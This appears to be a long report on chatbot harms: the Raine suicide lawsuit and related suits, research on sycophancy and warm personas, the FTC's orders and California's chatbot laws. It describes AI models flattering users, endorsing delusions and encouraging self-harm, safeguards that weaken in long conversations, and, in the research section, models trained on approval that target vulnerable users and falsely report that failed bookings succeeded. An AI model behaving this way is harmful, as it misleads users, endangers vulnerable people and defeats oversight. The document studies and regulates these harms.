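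Safeguards that weaken during a long conversation suggest unintended behaviour, because the model first gives the reply its developer asked for and later gives one its developer had forbidden. OpenAI might gain from a longer conversation, but it gains nothing from a dangerous answer. The company has an interest in this explanation, since a technical failure sounds better than a deliberate choice. The family's lawyers call it a distraction and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning at all, even in a first exchange. If the transcripts confirm this, the length of the conversations cannot be the whole explanation.

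### A design that relied on an untested safeguard

The family's theory and OpenAI's admission can both be true. OpenAI told its model to stay in conversations about suicide and gave it a memory and a warm manner, which made long, intimate conversations more likely. It relied on the ban on encouraging self-harm to keep those conversations safe. If OpenAI had tested the ban only with single prompts, it had no good evidence that the model would obey it in long conversations, where it mattered most. The dangerous reply would then be model misalignment, but OpenAI would be responsible for the decision to rely on the ban.

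OpenAI also controlled what happened when the model failed. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for song lyrics and whole books, and allege that OpenAI could have stopped Adam's conversations or sent them to a person for review. Automatic stopping would have missed some dangerous messages, such as the photograph that scored 0%, and interrupted some harmless ones, such as a student's questions about *Hamlet*. But a rule that acted on dozens of flags over several weeks would not have depended on any one message.

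How much blame this puts on OpenAI depends on when it learned of the weakness. The company wrote in August 2025 that it had learned of the problem "over time". If it learned after April, Adam's case is closer to a foreseeable failure that nobody had checked for. If it knew earlier and left the product unchanged, it had accepted the risk. Pressure to keep users engaged could explain that decision, but so could a shortage of staff or a belief that the problem was rare.

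Later improvements suggest that the weakness was at least partly fixable. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to detect risk that emerges gradually. OpenAI may not have been able to make the same changes in 2024, but a test of long conversations would have shown that they were needed.

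### The Raine suit and the other cases

The Raines have asked for a jury trial. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under the name *In re: ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Raines' case, which was pending in the same San Francisco court, was presumably one of them. OpenAI wrote at the time that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more cases.

In late May 2026, it was still undecided whether ChatGPT's design was legally defective, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The court first has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because product liability does not cover services, and OpenAI has called it a "software based service". A federal trial judge in the Garcia case treated Character.AI's app as a product for some claims, but that ruling does not bind a California court.

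The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court. It alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI wanted the case dismissed because Adams's estate had already sued in state court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue, reasoning that whether the chatbot's conduct caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's. The ruling did not concern design.

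Other plaintiffs include a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*) and a Canadian mother whose daughter died by suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October 2026.

One of those three concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT knew his age, discussed suicide with him 23 days before he died and alerted nobody. OpenAI has said that it will handle all such cases with care, transparency and respect. By the time of that conversation, a California law had been named after Adam Raine and OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations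 are accurate, the hurried launch of GPT-4o cannot directly explain ChatGPT's behavior in this case, and the court will have to examine later models and safeguards.

### What discovery could settle

In discovery, each side can demand the other's documents before trial. Drafts of the Model Spec and comments on them could show why OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation. Advice from clinicians would suggest the reason was safety, while a product manager's complaint that refusals shortened sessions would support the family's case. Training records could show whether OpenAI had trained the versions Adam used on that wording.

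Dated test results would show when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened and who knew. The family's lawyers could also ask whether staff had proposed acting on repeated self-harm flags, and why the company had not done so. If the company rejected such a proposal because of user growth, that would be evidence that its incentives were misaligned, even if every dangerous reply was unintended.

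An expert could use the sealed transcripts to mark each message in which Adam was at risk, note whether ChatGPT's reply followed the rules, and check whether failures became more common as conversations grew. With access to the old models, the expert could then replay those messages without the preceding conversation. If the replies were safe without the history but dangerous with it, that would support OpenAI's account. Dangerous replies either way would mean that the safeguard was faulty from the start. Running the same messages through versions from before and after February 2025 would show whether the rule change made a difference.

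## Experiments on user approval, warm personas and long conversations

An expert can't replay Adam Raine's messages without models that OpenAI has withdrawn. Researchers outside the company have instead trained and tested models they chose themselves, so they can change one thing at a time and compare the results. Their experiments can't establish what happened inside OpenAI or Character.AI, but they can show whether a suspected cause can produce the harm.

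### People's preference for agreeable answers

Training on approval encourages flattery only if people approve of being flattered. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using Anthropic data in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They described each pair by 23 features, including whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from them. It predicted 71.3% of new cases correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

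But users are often right, and agreeing with them then isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. People's choices seem to reward flattery only in some kinds of conversation, so a developer that checks only the average may miss the problem.

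Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested people's reactions directly. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

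The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a flattering model, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others got one that did not flatter. The flattered group felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A 2025 preprint of the study suggests that they were less willing to make amends partly because the flattering replies less often mentioned the other person or that person's point of view.

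Participants had only one conversation and reported what they intended to do, so the study shows their initial reactions but not whether flattery brings people back for months. A thumbs-up rating records the same kind of reaction, so a reward based on such ratings, like the one OpenAI added in April 2025, would probably favour the flattering model.

### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval to see what they would learn. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In one setting it acted as a therapist for users who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence. The training worked as follows:

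1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 76,800 starting situations, each with a user, some background and a problem.
2. The model in training replied to the user. Its replies varied at random, so some happened to be more indulgent than others.
3. A separate copy of Llama played the user and rated the reply.
4. The researchers labelled the exchanges with especially high ratings as thumbs-up and those with especially low ratings as thumbs-down.
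5. A training method called KTO adjusted the model to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. KTO can learn from single ratings, which companies get free from their users, so nobody has to compare two replies to the same message.
6. The adjusted model replied to users again, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Chai's 2023 system used a score to choose between replies, but this procedure changes the model itself.

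In the therapy setting, the model's advice was almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users to give in to temptation. In a second setting, where it booked travel and the booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about an error. It also learned to play down risks to people who were undecided about something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views. The researchers had rewarded only approval and had not asked for any of this behaviour.

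In these first runs every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would rate harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It recognised them from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

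To see why training would produce such a narrow strategy, suppose users rate replies from 0 to 1, and only the gameable 2% like harmful encouragement.

| What the model does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

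Targeting the 2% gives the highest average, so training favours it. That average is only 0.012 higher than the average from giving everyone sound advice, and a company that watched it would see a slightly more popular chatbot.

Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also often missed the change, with the trained models scoring no worse than the original. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Those tests don't contain the personal details that set off the harmful replies.

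The researchers tried two safeguards, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy. They also had GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training. This helped more, but the booking assistant replaced its lies with attempts to talk users out of travelling, which are harder to detect. Like Birch, a company could therefore add safeguards in good faith, see better test results and release a harmful model.

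When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so it is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, and reading it would not reliably expose the problem.

The main weakness is that the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how many there are. Conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. The researchers saw similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. A larger model might resist these effects better because of more thorough safety training, or it might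 be better at recognising vulnerable users. Companies also combine user approval with other rewards, which could reduce the effect.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Approval may not be the main source of sycophancy in ordinary assistants. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested copies of three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from each stage of training. After pre-training, the developers had fine-tuned the models on example replies, then trained them on preferences between pairs of replies. Two of the models were then also rewarded for answers a program could check.

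At every stage, the researchers ran three tests, which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table averages the results across the three models.

| Test (higher means more sycophantic) | After pre-training | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
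|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, which sided with users 82% of the time before a stage that rewarded checkable answers rather than anyone's approval, and 94% of the time afterward.

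These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues, because training on approval can make a model manipulative even if models can also become sycophantic without it. Preference training on a fixed set of comparisons is also milder than repeatedly training a model on its own users' ratings. Approval may still have had an indirect influence, since developers often use existing chatbots to write example replies, and those chatbots may have learned to flatter from people's ratings.

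Yang and colleagues argue that if sycophancy arises in the early stages of training, the developers' choice of data matters more than users' preferences. But this doesn't show that the cause is commercial. Two of the three models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit with little to gain from keeping people talking. The content of the training text and example replies explains these models' sycophancy better than a wish for engagement does. The same could be true of some flattery in commercial chatbots, although findings from small open models may not apply to them.

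### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Companies often deliberately give their chatbots a warm persona. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what other effects this has. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, and trained five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o, on the result. They instructed the rewriting model to keep every factual detail, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend (the instructions appear in a 2025 preprint of the paper).

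The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four, and the gap was wider when the user sounded sad or stated a wrong belief.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
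| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. That average is still large relative to the original models' error rates, which were low on some of the tests.

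Retraining a model on anything can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth itself probably caused the warm models' additional errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. A company that ran only those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

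Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to write warmly, but the models also developed an unwanted tendency to agree with false beliefs. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that has learned from human writing picks up both habits. If the rewritten replies used for training kept their facts, the models generalized wrongly from sound examples. But the rewriting may have softened some corrections, in which case the examples themselves were faulty.

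In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not change how strongly a flattering reply affected readers' judgement. The danger of a warm persona may therefore come more from what it leads the model to say than from how it sounds.

The tests mostly used factual questions with a sentence or two added about the user, not long conversations with people in distress. A company could also train for warmth and accuracy together. The results are a reason to test whether a warm persona agrees with users when they are wrong, but they do not prove that every warm chatbot does so.

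### Measuring and limiting drift from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues found that a model can also drift from its assistant character during emotional conversations. They developed a way to measure and limit this drift.

As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how the researchers averaged these activations over the model's ordinary replies as an assistant, and separately over its replies in many other roles. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction that points towards the assistant character, which they call the assistant axis. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the model's current activations, the product h·v measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

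To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum, τ, for h·v within its normal range. When h·v falls below τ, the software adds (τ − h·v)v to the activations; otherwise, it does not change them. For example, if the minimum is 10 and h·v is 4, the software adds 6v, which raises h·v to 10 and leaves the activations unchanged in every other direction.

In their case studies, Lu and colleagues found that models drifted from their character for three reasons. Some users tried to break the character with a single crafted message, and others escalated slowly. In the remaining conversations, the subject matter alone caused the drift, so users could receive harmful replies without seeking them. Models that drifted reinforced delusions, supported users' isolation or encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, the models behaved less harmfully.

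The replays have a weakness, because a real user would have responded differently to safer replies. But the experiments show that a model can become harmful during a conversation even though its training and its operator's instructions stay the same.

Researchers can compute similar directions for single traits, such as sycophancy, and some call them persona vectors. Yang and colleagues report that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked such vectors through training and found that they had largely formed before post-training began. During post-training, a developer may therefore be strengthening or weakening traits the model already has, and a persona chosen for one trait may bring others with it.

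### Delusion and crisis tests across developers

If commercial aims largely determined how chatbots treat vulnerable people, models from the same company should behave alike. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models from four companies. The messages were written as if a stressed, isolated man had sent one a day while becoming convinced that technology was being used against him. Four psychology students rated each reply and looked for the point when the model began to treat his beliefs as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also checked when the model first advised him to use the chatbot less or stop using it.

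| Model | First treated as a possible mental health problem | First advised less use of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | Never |

Anthropic's models were at both ends of the range. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem, while its successor did within a week. Anthropic's business had not changed fundamentally between the two, so the improvement probably came from how it trained them. The models that never recognised the problem became more supportive as the man got worse, but they kept engaging with his beliefs.

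Early recognition isn't always better. By day 3 the man had only slept badly and worried that someone was watching him through his devices, and the researchers criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating ordinary anxiety as illness. GPT-5.1 Instant had the opposite fault, recognising the problem but never suggesting that he take a break from using it. A company that wanted to keep its users might prefer that, but OpenAI had also instructed its models, in its Model Spec, to stay in conversations with distressed people, possibly for clinical reasons. The replies alone don't show which explanation is right. The researchers ran only one conversation with each model, so another run might have given different dates, and the companies have since replaced most of these models.

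In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which GPT-5.1 then graded. For the following message they returned to the original transcript, so the model's replies never affected what came later. In earlier checks, this kind of automatic grading agreed with the majority of human raters about 78% of the time.

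| Model | Replies that endorsed a delusion | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

The researchers chose the conversations in each column because they contained the behaviour in question, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Across all the models and settings they tested, endorsement of delusions ranged from 0.2% to 62.3%, and discouragement of self-harm from 5.7% to 71.1%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, seldom endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a good score on one measure can be misleading.

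Moore and colleagues advise against ranking companies by these results, because the models came out at different times. There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and other models had to continue conversations they might never have got into. The self-harm column depends on excerpts from six people. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research, and an OpenAI model graded the replies. The models also ran without the system prompts and memory that a real product would have.

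Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable. The share of replies in which OpenAI's models endorsed delusions fell from 37% to 1%, even though the company set a target for daily users and began selling advertising over the same period. Commercial pressure evidently did not prevent the improvement. It may have helped, since lawsuits and bad publicity gave OpenAI a financial reason to fix the problem.

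The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with more of the earlier conversation included. With 350 additional messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations had that many messages, so part of the rise may be due to other differences between long and short conversations. But in a further analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. This supports OpenAI's statement that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and suggests that the model was doing more than copying its earlier mistakes.

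### What developers could have known

Published experiments also affect how far a company can call a harm unforeseen. Eighteen months before OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that people favor answers that agree with them. Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues described the risk of training on thumbs-up ratings. Even if nobody at OpenAI raised the problem, a careful team could have found it in the literature. Chai had less warning, because it published its method before either paper appeared.

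The preprint on warmth came out in July 2025, before OpenAI promised that October to make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI may have tested whether its new personalities also wrongly agreed with users, and found that they seldom did. If it did not test for this, any increase in wrong agreement would have been at least foreseeable.

A product team could reasonably have doubted that results from an 8-billion-parameter model with simulated users would apply to ChatGPT. But the team had ratings from real users, which Williams and colleagues lacked. It could have compared the replies that distressed users liked with those that everyone else liked, and looked for harmful ones before training on them.

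## Rules aimed at companies' incentives: the FTC inquiry and California's chatbot laws

Outside researchers can't see which replies a company's distressed users liked, or what its staff wrote to each other about those replies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can order a company to hand over its research and internal documents, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven chatbot companies. California has passed two laws on how chatbots must behave, SB 243 in 2025 and SB 1119 in 2026. Most of the laws' rules apply whether or not the company wanted the harmful behaviour.

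### The FTC's orders to seven companies

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission compel companies to answer questions for a study. The FTC said in its announcement that such studies have no specific law enforcement purpose, so receiving an order doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram and its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They left out Chai and Replika, which depend on companionship for more of their income than most of the seven do.

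The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to reply and required an official to swear to the answers. The commission asked for each chatbot's monthly revenue, broken down by source and by users' age. It also asked how companies choose, design and withdraw characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. For time spent, it requested the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles (the levels that half, a quarter and a twentieth of users exceed). These figures are more informative than an average, but they don't show how far the heaviest users exceed the 95th percentile.

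The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites media reports that some companies had released companion chatbots without adequately evaluating their effects on children. The commission also wanted to study how companies "monetize user engagement", so its questions cover both carelessness and financial incentives.

### Questions that would separate design from accident

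Several questions are about what people inside a company knew and wanted, which outsiders have been unable to establish in most cases so far.

| What the FTC demanded | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Any link the company has drawn between revenue and measures of use | Whether managers knew that longer or more frequent chats earned more |
| Plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors | Whether the company sought engagement |
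| Character designs chosen to compete with other companies | Whether staff wrote a trait such as jealousy to attract customers |
| System prompts for the 25 most popular characters in each age group | Whether a harmful trait came from written instructions or from the model |
| Safeguards the company considered but did not adopt, with reasons | Whether it accepted a known harm, and why |
| Documents about concerns raised by employees and contractors | Whether anyone foresaw the harm |
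| Research on links between the product and harm or engagement, including A/B tests | Whether the company measured harm as well as use |
| The job title of whoever approved each version | Who accepted the risk |

The question about rejected safeguards is probably the most useful. Rejecting a safeguard because it reduced daily use would be strong evidence of company incentive misalignment, whereas a company that rejected one because it blocked too many harmless conversations may simply have made a poor judgement. OpenAI's documents on employee concerns should include the Slack messages about HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, if staff described the flattery as a problem for users.

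Other questions are less precise. The commission asked about features that are "designed to, or did or are likely to" increase use, so a company could list all of these together without saying which ones it designed for that purpose. The commission also asked how companies trained their models but did not specifically request their reward signals or the weight of each, so a company could describe its training in general terms and leave out how much it rewarded user approval.

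The public may not learn which company gave which answer, because the FTC said it would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. A finding that several unnamed companies had rejected safeguards in order to protect growth would show that the problem was common, but not whether it caused a particular death.

Such studies often take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In June 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, discussed a forthcoming report with Miller and Swift (2026) in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. According to the article, lawmakers need empirical evidence because anecdotes and high-profile incidents have dominated the debate. Ferguson also signalled that the agency would be cautious about enforcement at first. The commission does not appear to have published the report yet.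 In September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission also has a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

### What California removed from SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 began as a broader bill than the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The table compares the March draft, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), with the final text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

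| Subject | Draft of March 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to stop a chatbot giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use | No rule |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For anyone if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors are always told, with a reminder every three hours to take a break |
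| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that includes referral to a crisis service | Kept |
| Annual report | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to a crisis service, and what its protocols are |
| Outside audits | Regular | No rule |
| Sexual content for minors | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct |
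| Lawsuits | Injured people can sue | Kept |

Anyone injured by a violation, adult or child, can seek a court order, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The clause on rewards was the part of the bill most clearly aimed at a company's choices. Slot machines keep people playing by paying out at unpredictable intervals, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics told legislators that digital products had long used the same technique. But the clause was hard to apply to language models because their replies vary at random, so almost any chatbot could be said to reward its users unpredictably.

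The same clause would have required steps against "encouraging increased engagement", whatever the cause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives an unprompted "I miss you" message as an example. A company has to build the software that sends such a message, but the model may write the words.

That analysis attributes chatbots' flattery to training that rewards pleasant short-term exchanges. As an example of the danger, it quotes a chatbot encouraging a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. The reply comes from the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but the analysis does not mention that they had trained the model to win the approval of simulated users. A legislator reading it could easily have concluded that ordinary chatbots behave this way.

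The change to the annual reports also removed a way to find unintended behaviour. If a chatbot began to raise suicide more often after an update, the update would be an obvious possible cause, although some of those messages might be appropriate questions to a distressed user. The number of referrals is harder to interpret because it can rise when more users are in distress or when the chatbot gets better at recognising distress. It also does not show how often the chatbot gave a harmful reply.

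TechNet, an industry group, said in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that legislators dropped the audits after companies had demonstrated the burden of compliance and the risk of disclosing proprietary information. It is less clear why legislators dropped the rewards clause, which was still in the bill in July 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had called the clause unconstitutional, and industry groups opposed the bill as a whole, but that does not show what changed legislators' minds.

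SB 243 relies on injured people to sue and does not assign enforcement to a public agency. TechNet said in its 2026 letter that there was still no empirical record of whether the law worked. Companies don't have to send their first annual reports until July 2027.

### Adam's Law

In 2025 Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 1064, which would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. Under that rule, a company's intentions and its efforts to prevent harm would have mattered little. No developer can yet guarantee that its model will never give a harmful reply, and Newsom said the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

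The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI, but they halted it after criticism from child safety groups and others. Padilla's SB 1119 builds on the framework in that measure. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Its official name is "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine.

Its main duties apply to companion chatbots that children can use, including general assistants that can meet a user's social needs. An operator must either determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children.

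The new law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors but keeps its rules for users of all ages. National Law Review (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no later date for deleting the old duties. California may therefore have neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits for the first six months of 2027.

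From July, an operator must by default turn off push notifications for children, end each continuous session after an hour, and limit chatting to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. The daily limit is well below the time Adam Raine allegedly spent on ChatGPT each day shortly before he died.

The limits also reduce what a company can gain by training a chatbot to prolong conversations with children. They do much less to discourage the company from seeking return visits, because a child who chats for two hours every day still counts as a daily user.

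Memory of earlier conversations must be off by default for children under 16. For those aged 16 or 17, an operator may leave memory on if it has effective controls against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The law suggests limiting conversations with many turns as one such control. This requirement is the clearest example in either law of a rule aimed at a fault that no company is likely to want. OpenAI has described nearly the same fault, admitting that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

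However, the law lets older teenagers continue a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A 17-year-old sending one message a minute for two hours a day would add 840 messages to a conversation in a week. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, delusional replies became more common as messages accumulated. Ending a session after an hour doesn't solve that problem if the next session continues the same conversation.

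### Which cause each provision assumes

An operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent replies to children that encourage self-harm, discourage the child from taking breaks or talking to an appropriate adult about a safety concern, or suggest that the child needs to return often. The same requirement covers replies that claim the chatbot is human or has emotions, express romantic interest, encourage emotional reliance or flatter excessively. Several of these rules describe replies from earlier cases, such as the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The researchers could not tell whether companies had designed those farewells, but a regulator applying this law could require measures against them without settling that question.

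| Provision of SB 1119 | Effect on company incentives | Effect on unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications off by default | Removes one way to bring children back | Little |
| Time limits | Make very long use less valuable | Reduce exposure to a faulty model |
| Memory off by default | Removes a feature that can deepen attachment | Stops earlier conversations from influencing new ones |
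| No requests for purchases to keep a relationship going | Blocks a way to profit from attachment | Covers a model that has learned such requests from fiction |
| Measures against flattery and discouraging breaks | Stop a company from asking for this behaviour | Require a company to try to prevent it |
| Risk assessment before release | Records what the company knew | Makes the company examine harms it did not intend |
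| Outside audit | May uncover neglected duties | May show that safeguards do not work |

Because of the word "reasonable", whether a company has broken the rule depends partly on the company's conduct. Alder, which ordered its chatbot to flatter, would plainly break the rule. Birch had tried to prevent flattery, so it would have a good defence even if its chatbot flattered children. Cedar's position would depend on what it did after its researcher warned about flattery.

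The penalty also depends on intent. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. For a single violation affecting 2,000 children, the maximum would be $10 million if it was negligent and $30 million if it was intentional. The law does not specify whether a company that goes ahead after a warning is acting intentionally. If it is, the memo from Cedar's researcher could triple the company's maximum penalty.

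A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue for damages over violations of most of the rules on the chatbot's behaviour and settings. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Unlike SB 243, the new law does not guarantee a minimum payment.

### Risk assessments and audits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and document what it has done to reduce them. A substantial modification is one that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably have counted as one, so the company would have had to describe its evaluations before release instead of in a postmortem.

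The operator must cite the public benchmarks and relevant research it consulted, and if it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. This is sensible because Williams and colleagues found that standard public tests often missed the harm caused by training on approval. The citations would also help show what a company could have foreseen. But an operator has to cite only what it consulted, so the disclosure will be short if it consulted few sources.

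An outside auditor must examine the company's safeguards by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later. Further audits follow every two years, and before any substantial modification for which the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary documents, including records of how well the safeguards performed in tests. However, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has policies that comply with the law and follows them. An auditor who checks documents without testing the model could miss a tendency that the company's own tests had missed.

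Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. On the figures available, that includes most of the businesses that depend on selling companionship, such as Chai, Character.AI and Replika. Large companies such as Meta will need audits, although companionship is a small part of what they sell. The exemption spares small companies a heavy cost, but it also means that the companies with the strongest commercial reason to keep users attached don't need audits.

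Most of the audit results will stay private. Operators must publish a high-level summary and send a fuller one to the state's attorney general, who can request the report itself for cause but must keep it confidential. The law has two versions of the audit section, and only one requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. Which version applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027.

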